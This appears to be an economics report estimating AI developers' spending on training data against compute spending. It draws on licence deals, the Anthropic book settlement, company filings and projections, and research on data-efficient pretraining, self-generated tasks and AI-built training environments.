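### What developers have paid for text

Licence prices show what text costs when its owner can withhold it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* documents 78 deals between 2020 and 2025, in a market where a fairly small number of buyers and sellers account for much of the activity. In large deals, the buyer usually pays a fixed fee for time-limited access to a collection. Free public datasets such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, hold prices down because a seller can charge only for what its collection adds to them.

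One of the best-known prices is the $60 million that Google agreed to pay Reddit in 2024, a deal listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, $60 million would pay for about 28 billion words. Reddit's users have almost certainly written many more than that, so Google paid less per word than even a very low wage would imply. The comparison is inexact because Google bought access to posts that Reddit can also license to others, while someone who commissions new text can keep it exclusive.

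Anthropic's settlement with authors cost much more per word. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The Authors Guild counts 482,460 eligible works, which makes $3,109 each before costs. Owners claimed 440,490 of them. A first payment of $2,203.56 per title, about 70% of the total, was due in November 2026. That implies a total of about $3,150 per claimed title even after lawyers' fees, because claimants also share the money for unclaimed works. The rest will follow once Anthropic has listed its shares and made its final payment. Authors and publishers split the money for each title.

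The table compares these rates for a book of 70,000 words, the length that Kandpal and Raffel's $150 implies. The last row assumes, for illustration, that buying and scanning a printed copy costs $20.

| Basis | Per book | Per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 | $44,000 |
| Kandpal and Raffel's wage rate | $150 | $2,100 |
| Buying and scanning a copy | $20 | $290 |

The $3,109 per book settled a piracy claim, so it is not a market price for training data. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) explains that Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. But he found against Anthropic for downloading and keeping pirated copies. The settlement spared the company a trial in which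 damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. It also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, which a buyer of data would not normally agree to.

The payment per book also depends on which books are counted. Anthropic reportedly downloaded seven million copies, but the Authors Guild says only about 500,000 titles remained after the parties removed duplicates and works that did not qualify. The settlement comes to $214 for each copy downloaded. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, and the court declined to consider them.

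Whether the $1.5 billion counts as data spending is debatable. Anthropic paid the money because of how it had obtained training data, but it paid years later and got no new data in return. The sum equals 37% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent developing models in 2025. Including it would make the company's ratio of data spending to compute spending jump, and the ratio would probably fall soon afterwards.

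### How copyright rulings could change the bill

Alsup also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. If higher courts agree, a developer can lawfully train on a book for the price of one copy plus scanning. Buying all 482,460 books in the settlement at $20 each would have cost less than $10 million. Publishers would then have little power to demand more for books already on sale, and developers that now pay for licences partly to avoid lawsuits might stop renewing them. Licences for material that a developer cannot buy and scan, such as a private archive or a live feed of new posts, should hold their value better.

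Other courts may disagree with Alsup's ruling, though. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review it in this case, so it does not bind courts elsewhere. TechSpot reports that some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately, and that similar cases against OpenAI, Meta and Google are still in progress. Music publishers are also demanding $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and other works, or up to $150,000 each, which is nearly 50 times the payment per book. This is only a demand. Because it concerns alleged piracy, even a victory for the publishers might not mean that developers have to pay to train on music they obtained legally.

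A ruling that training itself requires permission would have a larger effect. Developers could not negotiate with the owner of every web page, so they would probably drop much of the text they now use and pay for the rest. Since data and pretraining compute appear to be complements, total spending on text would probably rise even as the amount of text fell. As a rough guide, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would cost $16 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate, so five developers each buying one would spend $80 billion. Most of that would be a one-time payment for existing text, so it would do little to keep annual data spending near $100 billion.

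Copyright also has little to do with the purchases that have grown fastest, which are RL tasks that vendors write to order and sell under contract. DePue estimates that vendors receive roughly $7 billion a year for these tasks, and developers would owe that money however the courts rule on books and songs. A ruling against developers might even increase those sales, because text that a vendor's own contractors wrote carries less legal risk.

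## What developers' accounts and plans show

Data vendors know only their own sales, and estimates like Kandpal and Raffel's depend on assumed wages. Developers know what they pay for data, and much more about their finances became public in 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January, Anthropic filed to list its own in October, and a journalist obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025.

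The published breakdowns of these accounts give figures for compute but not for data. Subtracting compute from total costs gives an upper limit on data spending. OpenAI's internal projections do include figures for data spending, for 2025 and 2030.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Revenue in the same half was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were $16.979 billion, including $8.034 billion for everything other than compute and infrastructure.

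That $8 billion includes Anthropic's data spending, unless the company counts some of it as infrastructure, so data spending was less than 0.90 times total compute spending. This is a very loose upper limit, because the $8 billion also covered salaries, marketing and offices.

The filing also includes a figure for research and development, which R&D World, a trade publication, puts at $9.74 billion for the same six months. This overlaps with compute spending, because the two add up to $18.7 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than Anthropic's entire operating costs. The research figure must therefore include at least $1.7 billion of compute, and probably much more. Epoch AI estimates that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on developing models. If that share still held in early 2026, R&D compute cost about $5.4 billion and all other research cost $4.3 billion. Spending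 on data would then be at most 0.81 times spending on R&D compute, and in practice less, because the $4.3 billion also covers researchers' pay.

Third-quarter figures put a tighter limit on Anthropic's spending on data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, citing an amended version of the prospectus. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, puts compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion of that, which leaves $7.7 billion. Some of the remainder cannot be spending on data, because about $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity and Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares.

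Anthropic excludes both items from its adjusted operating margin, which was 15%. That margin implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, against a reported loss of $567 million, so the two items came to $3.1 billion. Subtracting them leaves about $4.6 billion for cash salaries, marketing, offices, data and everything else, or 0.46 times compute spending. The same calculation for the second quarter gives just under 0.7.

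Part of that fall reflects the price of chips. Anthropic attributes its loss to buying $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the same chips had cost half as much under a long contract, compute spending would have been $7.4 billion and the ceiling would have been 0.62 instead of 0.46, with no change in the data or chips Anthropic used. A chip shortage can therefore lower the data-to-compute ratio even when a developer wants as much data as before. Rijo also notes that the quarterly figures are unaudited.

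The true ratio is probably far below any of these ceilings. The only reported figure for Anthropic's data purchases is the $1 billion or more that it had discussed spending on RL environments in the year from September 2025. Its compute spending in the four quarters to September 2026 was about $21 billion, with roughly $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The $2.4 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 minus the $4.4 billion given in the filing for the first nine months of that year. It fits well with the filing's figures of $2.0 billion for the quarter before and $3.4 billion for the quarter after.

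If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments, that was about 5% of its compute spending. Licences and other expert work would raise the ratio, but they would have to cost several times as much as the environments to bring it near the ceiling. Anthropic may also have spent less than it discussed spending.

### Compute contracts that run past 2030

In the amended prospectus, Anthropic also reports about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

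龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for servers under a single contract. That is $15 billion a year, about twice DePue's estimate of what all developers combined pay data vendors.

The commitments also give a rough idea of Anthropic's compute spending in 2030. After the first twelve months, about $378 billion remains to be paid over three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. To match that, Anthropic alone would have to spend more on data than DePue expects from the entire industry. If only 60% of the compute went to R&D, matching that share would still take $70 billion a year.

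Anthropic might pay less than this. 龙 points out that either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, and that planning permission, grid connections and missing parts can delay data centres. Anthropic may also spend more, since it will presumably sign further contracts before 2030.

The near-absence of data from the commitments is weak evidence about how much data Anthropic plans to buy. A developer has to reserve chips years ahead because someone has to build the data centre, but it can start and stop work with a data vendor at short notice. It could therefore plan to buy ten times as much data in 2030 without having signed anything yet.

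Lack of money does not explain the low ratio either. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Including its credit line, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, about twenty times DePue's estimate of annual vendor revenue. It could therefore pay for much more data at current prices if it wanted the data and could get it.

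So either more data is not worth its price to Anthropic, or vendors cannot supply enough good data. Barber and Denain's interviewees described the second problem. The difference matters for 2030 because spending would rise as vendors learned to produce more only if supply is what limits it.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese developers are much smaller, but their accounts are more detailed. Epoch AI's breakdown of these accounts has no line for data or labelling fees, so those fees are part of what remains after compute and staff costs. At MiniMax, the remainder was $86 million in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $142 million spent on R&D compute. At Z.ai, it was $48 million in the first half of the year, compared with $183 million. Dividing each remainder by R&D compute spending gives the ceilings of 0.61 and 0.26 mentioned earlier.

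Denain and Wu explain in a note that Z.ai's reported R&D compute covers only fees to outside suppliers, although the company also owns and leases some equipment. The cost of that equipment is presumably included in the $48 million, so the most Z.ai could have spent on data is less than that, and its compute spending is higher than reported.

The MiniMax figure has a different problem, which is that its sources disagree about R&D compute. Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. They can't both be right unless they count different things. If the twelve-month figure were correct and MiniMax had spent evenly, nine months of compute would have cost about $106 million. The remainder would then be $122 million, and the ceiling would rise above 1. The $142 million figure is probably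 better because it is cited to a specific page of the prospectus, but a ceiling calculated by subtraction is sensitive to discrepancies like this one.

These ceilings also leave out data work by employees. Adding all salaries to the remainder brings the ratio to R&D compute spending to 0.94 for MiniMax and 0.66 for Z.ai. So even if every employee had worked only on data and neither company had spent anything on marketing or rent, data would still have cost less than R&D compute.

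### OpenAI's audited accounts

Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified them. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. It paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. Zitron thinks this most likely paid for training models.

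That leaves $8.59 billion for researchers' pay, data, and any R&D compute from other suppliers. If Zitron is right about the Microsoft payments, OpenAI therefore spent less than 0.81 times as much on data as on R&D compute in 2025. The ratio would have been as high as 0.81 only if OpenAI had paid its researchers nothing and bought all its R&D compute from Microsoft.

For 2024, subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute from the audited total of $7.8 billion leaves $2.8 billion. This gives a ceiling of 0.56 on the ratio of data spending to R&D compute spending. The ceiling is less certain because the compute estimate is built from press reports.

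### OpenAI's projections for data

The Information has reported two sets of internal OpenAI projections that include data costs. In the earlier set, which seems to date from 2024, the cost of training data falls from $500 million to $200 million a year. In the later set, from 2025, data-related costs rise from $1 billion that year to $8 billion in 2030.

The $8 billion is forty times the $200 million, but the two figures may not cover the same costs. "Training data" could mean mostly licences for existing text and images, with experts' fees recorded elsewhere. "Data-related costs" sounds broader and could include experts, RL environments and the software to manage them. If so, some of the increase comes from the wider category, and OpenAI's expectations for the same costs rose less than fortyfold.

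Even so, a change of category is unlikely to explain a planned eightfold rise. The earlier projection makes sense for a company that expects to buy archives. It pays a publisher once for decades of back issues and then only for new ones, so its costs fall. RL tasks, by contrast, lose their value once models find them easy, so the developer has to keep buying harder ones for each field. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* describes developers teaching models to use Salesforce's software for customer records, Zendesk's for customer support and Cerner's for health records. Each application needs its own environment, and few tasks carry over from one to another.

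OpenAI's projected $1 billion for 2025 also fits Time's figure of roughly $1 billion per major developer better than the insiders' total of over $10 billion. OpenAI was among the largest buyers, so the insiders' total could be right only if the other four large developers each spent well over $1 billion or OpenAI exceeded its projection.

### Setting the data plan against the compute plan

OpenAI projected more than $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025, so the planned data-to-compute ratio was at most 0.11. The Microsoft payments alone came to $10.59 billion, which gives a ratio of 0.09 if data spending went as planned.

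OpenAI projected that it would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Its planned rise in data spending from $1 billion to $8 billion over five years works out to 1.5-fold growth a year. If growth were steady, data spending would reach $1.5 billion in 2026, or 0.08 times compute spending. OpenAI therefore planned a large increase in data spending but an even faster one in compute spending, so data spending would shrink relative to compute.

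The closest compute figure for 2030 is a cumulative total. 龙 relays a report from The Information that, as of August 2026, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, including the cost of serving users. If this covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year, and the $8 billion for data would be 0.05 times that average. If half of the average went to R&D, the ratio of data spending to R&D compute would be 0.11, about the same as in 2025. Compute spending has been rising so quickly that it will probably be above its five-year average by 2030, which would make both ratios lower.

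| Company and period | Data spending | Compute measure | Data-to-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than $8.0 billion | All compute and infrastructure, $8.9 billion | Below 0.90 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Less than $4.6 billion | All compute and infrastructure, $9.9 billion | Below 0.46 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Less than $86 million | R&D compute, $142 million | Below 0.61 |
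| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Less than $48 million | R&D compute, $183 million | Below 0.26 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (accounts) | Less than $8.6 billion | R&D payments to Microsoft, $10.6 billion | Below 0.81 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (projection) | $1 billion | R&D compute, over $9 billion | 0.11 or less |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projection, steady growth) | $1.5 billion | R&D compute, $19 billion | 0.08 |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 (projection, steady growth) | $21 billion | All compute, $750 billion | 0.03 |

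The first five ratios are upper limits for purchased data, and they differ mostly because of how much each company discloses in its accounts. Z.ai's is low partly because Epoch AI could remove its staff costs but could not do the same for Anthropic or OpenAI. The ratios therefore don't show that Anthropic relies more on data than Z.ai does.

The last row combines a data plan from 2025 with a compute plan from 2026. OpenAI has raised its compute plan since 2025, and there is some reason to think it has raised its data plan too. Mercor's revenue grew at least sixfold in the year to mid-2026. Zhan also described frontier developers as "budgeting billions" for environments alone, so it would be surprising if OpenAI, one of the largest, were spending only $1.5 billion on all its data. If OpenAI now plans to spend twice as much on data as it planned in 2025, the ratio in the last row would be about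 0.05.

OpenAI's plan is too low to support DePue's $100 billion forecast. If five developers each spent the $8 billion that OpenAI plans to spend, the total would be $40 billion. To reach $100 billion, each would have to spend two and a half times as much, or smaller developers would have to spend a lot. An upward revision of that size is quite possible, because OpenAI's projections have already changed so much. Matching compute would take a much larger increase, to more than nine times OpenAI's plan if R&D compute reaches $75 billion in 2030.

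### Data work on the payroll

OpenAI's in-house data team appears in its accounts as a staff cost. If pay for data work made up a fifth of what remained of OpenAI's 2025 research spending after subtracting the Microsoft payments and $1 billion of data purchases, it would total $1.5 billion. Counting that pay as data spending would raise the data-to-compute ratio from 0.09 to 0.24.

It is hard to say whether a fifth is too high or too low. If nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data in some form, as one of Huxiu's sources said, the share there could be much larger. But that description would also fit a researcher who spends one morning a week looking through training examples and the rest of the week designing experiments. A useful estimate would need timesheets, or at least job titles, and a rule for how to count people who do both data work and other work.

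### Synthetic data inside compute

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute for work other than final training runs, including synthetic data. If a tenth of that went to generating data, it came to $450 million, almost as much as the $500 million in the earlier data projection.

Counting synthetic data as data instead of compute would raise the ratio of data spending to R&D compute spending, because it would increase the first and reduce the second. If the $500 million was for 2024, the ratio would be 0.10 with synthetic data counted as compute and 0.21 with it counted as data. When it is counted as compute, a developer that replaces purchased tasks with generated ones will appear to spend less on data and more on compute, even if it spends the same total on its training set.

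### Data that comes with a company or a product

When a developer buys a whole company for its records, the price normally goes onto the balance sheet as an asset. Some of it may later be expensed over several years, under a heading that does not mention data. The cost of a multi-year licence can be spread out in a similar way. A developer could therefore pay for a great deal of data in one year and show only part of the cost in that year's expenses.

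Developers also get training data from their products. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI can train on their conversations where its terms and a user's settings permit it, and these conversations show what people ask for and where the model fails. Obtaining them is part of the cost of running the service, so it counts as inference or perhaps marketing. Prices in the Chinese market for user records suggest what such data might otherwise cost. The lowest price Huxiu quotes is about $150 for a record of one user's actions, so a million records would cost $150 million. A developer that offered customers a discount for permission to train on their work would have lower revenue but no data expense.

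A developer can also collect data from a rival's product. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $200,000 in total and would look like a small software bill in MiniMax's accounts. That is roughly 0.14% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

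## Experiments on training with less purchased data

OpenAI plans to spend eight times as much on data in 2030 as in 2025, on the assumption that it will still have to buy the data its models need. It could buy less if it trained for longer on the text it already has, or used models to generate more text or their own training exercises. Researchers have tested all three methods, and some of the savings are large. But most of the tests used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that GPT-4 had about a trillion.

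### Repeating the same text

The cheapest way to get more training out of a dataset is to repeat it. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that four passes over the same text worked almost as well as one pass over four times as much text. After many more passes, further training on the same text eventually stopped helping.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how quickly text loses value as it is repeated. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for between 1 and 16 passes. For each size, they also trained models for a single pass on various amounts of fresh text, to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as the repeated text. For example, if five passes over 1 billion tokens gave the same loss as one pass over 3 billion, the 4 billion repeated tokens would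 have lowered the loss as much as 2 billion new ones, so each would be worth half a new token.

By this measure, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, five passes are equivalent to having three times as much data, and ten passes to having 5.5 times as much. This is close to the three- to fivefold gain that Villalobos and colleagues assumed when they estimated the stock of public text.

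Larger models benefit from fewer passes over a fixed dataset. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, one with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes and one with 2 billion after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number of passes stayed near four. Code could be repeated less than prose, and repeating each portion several times in a row did far more harm than repeating the dataset as a whole. Accidental duplicates can also do harm. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, and in the worst case the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats using two thirds of the compute.

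Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic about large models. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and fitted a ceiling on what repetition can add, however many passes a developer makes:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

*D* is the number of fresh tokens, *N* is the number of parameters, and R* is the ceiling on what repetition can add, as a multiple of the original data. Here σ is a fitted exponent, not the elasticity of substitution. Both exponents are about −0.4, so the ceiling falls as the model or its dataset grows. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give a ceiling of about 4 for their largest model and 2 for a model with 3 billion parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters the ceiling is 0.2, so repetition could add no more than the equivalent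 of 20% more fresh text. That figure extrapolates to a model about 1,700 times larger than any they trained. Chai and Xiong found that model size hardly mattered when they held tokens per parameter fixed. If that remained true at a trillion parameters, repetition could still triple the data.

The two groups also disagree about overtrained models, which are trained on many tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues found that repeats are worth less in such models, while Chai and Xiong found that they are worth more. The likely reason is that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted formula. When extra data barely changes the loss, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the estimated amount of data. The trend disappeared when Chai and Xiong applied this indirect method to their own runs, so their direct measurement seems more trustworthy. However,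 they trained without weight decay, which developers normally use. Weight decay discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero, and it makes repetition less harmful.

### Spending more compute on a fixed dataset

Much of the recent progress comes from methods that prevent models from memorising their training text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started from models with strong weight decay and also trained them to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. For models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an ordinary model got worse after its sixteenth pass through the data, and altering the training text in several ways lowered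 the best loss from 4.015 to 3.805.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found larger savings in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which tested how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With weight decay about 30 times the usual strength, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would have done on 2.1 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised this to 3.75 times. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The researchers found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict, from fitted curves, that the savings would persist beyond that.

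If each of the five models makes 16 passes over the text, as their settings imply, training takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, which costs $134 at the rate used earlier of $1 per 10^18 operations. The method saves 550 million tokens, so it would save money if text cost more than about 24 cents per million tokens. Many licences would cost more than that.

The result reverses at frontier scale. With 10 trillion tokens and the same ratio of parameters to text, the dataset and the models would each be 50,000 times larger, so compute would cost 2.5 billion times as much, or about $340 billion. Spending that much on compute would save money only if text cost more than $12,000 per million tokens. Kandpal and Raffel's rate for paying people to write new text was about $1,600 per million. A developer would presumably use smaller models and save less data.

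Kim and colleagues also tested the method by continuing to train an existing model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on mathematical text. This is closer to how developers use purchased data. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the model with more data kept its original training settings. Changing just one of those settings, by using smaller batches, had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

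### Text that models write

A model can train on new versions of a document instead of repeating the original. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. A model with 300 million parameters trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as if it had trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Further rewrites would probably have added little. The gain rose to 1.80 times when the larger model instead inserted explanations into each document, making it much longer.

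In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) obtained bigger gains by training the rewriting model itself. They rewarded it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and covering material that the main model had not yet learned. Their largest main model had 2 billion parameters and only 4 billion tokens of real text to train on, a tenth of the usual amount. It averaged 54.5% on nine tests with repetition and 58.6% with rewriting. They estimated that rewriting was worth 3.4 times as much data as repetition.

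A model trained on unlimited fresh text for the same number of tokens scored 57.8%, so the rewritten text seems to have worked better than fresh text. The format of the tests probably explains part of the difference, because the rewriting model turned many documents into questions and answers, and most of the tests consist of questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the model trained on rewrites scored 47.3%, compared with 41.7% for the model trained on fresh text. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the model trained on rewrites did worse, with 53.9% compared with 56.5%.

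Both experiments also relied on an outside model for the rewriting. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens they allowed their own model. They argue that knowledge from the larger model does not explain all of the measured saving in data, but it could explain some of it, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

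Real text also remains necessary. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested mixtures of real and synthetic text by training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and confirmed the main findings on models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. The average score rose from 13.8 with no synthetic text to 16.8 when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mixture, then declined at higher shares. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. However, they extrapolated this figure too, and they used a small model to write the paraphrases. Their formula allows large gains when a model has as little text as Yu and Xiong's did, so the two results may be compatible.

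In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial, non-linguistic sequences before any real text. This saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining at 3 billion parameters, and gains persisted across models with up to 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Largest model | Distinct real text | Measured gain |
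|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding some tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million tokens | Worth 1.3 times the data |
| Averaging five models (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 1.4 billion each | 200 million tokens | Worth 3.75 times the data |
| Rewriting (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 300 million | 200 million tokens | Worth 1.5 to 1.8 times the data |
| Trained rewriting (Yu and Xiong) | 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | Worth 3.4 times as much as repetition |
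| Artificial sequences first (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 7 billion | Up to 100 billion tokens | Saved at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters |

None of these gains was measured at frontier scale. They were also measured against different baselines, so a developer that combined the methods could not expect the gains to multiply.

### Tasks that models set themselves

A model can also invent its own RL tasks. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), a model writes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Running the code shows whether a solution is correct and whether the task is at a useful level of difficulty. Nobody has to write tasks or answers, although the model was pretrained on human text.

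*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several successors. R-Zero trains one model to write mathematics questions that a second model is unsure about, and penalizes repeated questions. Agent0 adds tools and treats the most common answer among many attempts as correct. This avoids paying for an answer key, but a model that usually makes the same mistake would learn to make it more often. Other methods bring back outside material, evidently because their designers thought self-generated material was not enough. R-Few uses labelled examples, and SPICE writes its questions and answers from existing documents.

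*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns code and mathematics, where automatic checks are reliable. Developers can already get many such tasks almost free, as DeepSeek did when it extracted thousands from GitHub. Replacing them with tasks that a model sets for itself would barely reduce a bill made up mostly of legal, medical and office tasks, and no frontier developer is known to have replaced purchased tasks of those kinds this way.

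Learning from tasks also takes much more compute than learning from text. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that even late in pretraining, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning (RL), an attempt graded only as a pass or a fail gives at most 1 bit, and on the hardest tasks an attempt may take a million tokens. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and graders that give partial credit would raise the limit for RL. The essay suggests that RL teaches deep but narrow skills because it provides so little information per token. DeepMind's Go program was far better at Go than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If skills transfer that poorly, each new field will need its own tasks, whether people or models write them.

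*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains models without even human text. One model writes programs for a simple abstract computer, and a second tries to predict their output. The first is rewarded when the output is difficult to predict but still learnable. As compute increased, the second model became predictably better at modelling several kinds of natural data, although neither model had trained on any. The method is an early proof of concept, and it can teach only general skill at finding patterns, not facts such as which drugs interact.

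### Training environments built by AI

An RL environment is harder to generate than a puzzle because it needs working software, realistic records and a grader that the model can't trick. In *Agent World Model* (2026), an automated system wrote 1,000 environments, each with its own database. After an agent attempts a task, a program compares the database with its earlier state and passes the changes to an AI judge. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs environments alongside the model that learns in them, so that the environments get harder as the learner improves. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another method, in which agents break computer systems on purpose so that others can practise repairing them.

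Having models write environments could cost far less than paying people to build them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of doing this, and each used between 2.3 million and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 environments that passed verification. At $15 per million tokens, that is 34 to 43 cents per environment, not counting the cost of running the tests. Developers pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a task built by people, and one $2,000 task costs about as much as 5,000 built by models.

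But training on these tasks would cost far more than making them. Mercor's training of GLM 4.7 implied a compute cost of $280 per task. At that rate, one run on 5,000 tasks would cost $1.4 million, so Mechanize's argument that poor tasks waste compute still applies.

A good test would be to train the same model on human-built and AI-built environments and compare the results on real work, but apparently nobody has published one. *Envs-FORGE* trained models with 4 billion to 35 billion parameters, but compared its environments only with other AI-built ones and with no extra training. The indirect evidence is discouraging. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". To vibe code is to let AI write code without checking it carefully. An environment startup's founder said that making a grader hard to cheat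 takes "many many iterations".

Generating training data with simple rules avoids some of these faults. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), a program without any language model generates fictional worlds in which agents practise searching for information. Each extra world costs almost nothing, the answers are exact, and the model cannot have memorised them in pretraining. The paper reports that training in these worlds produces capable search agents, but also that human-built environments have richer language and better coverage of the fields where agents will work.

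*Agent World Model* reports that DeepSeek automatically generated thousands of environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, a large released model. This is the closest thing to evidence from the frontier. AI-built environments are therefore already useful enough for a leading developer to train on, though this doesn't show how many purchased environments they replaced.

### Knowledge that nobody recorded

DePue's objection to all of these methods is that even unlimited data efficiency "can't replace data that just doesn't exist in the first place". He means tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down, and undocumented procedures inside organisations. For example, if a hospital ward always phones the pharmacy before changing a certain prescription, but nobody has recorded this, rereading or rewriting public text won't reveal it.

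He is right about that, but a developer may not have to buy the information. A reader commenting on DePue's post suggests that models could learn on the job, inside a customer's own systems, and that the customer would keep whatever the models learn. The hospital's model would learn the rule about the pharmacy, and nobody would record any spending on data. DePue himself expects consumer products to supply a lot of data, and Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' activity.

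How quickly a model could learn this way depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible ways to handle an unusual case, and the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. Each result provides at most 1 bit of information, so the model would need at least ten results to identify the right procedure, and probably many more. If each attempt were a month-long project, that would take at least ten months. A colleague could give the same information in one written sentence. Learning on the job should therefore work best where people already explain their corrections, and worst where results are slow or mistakes are dangerous.

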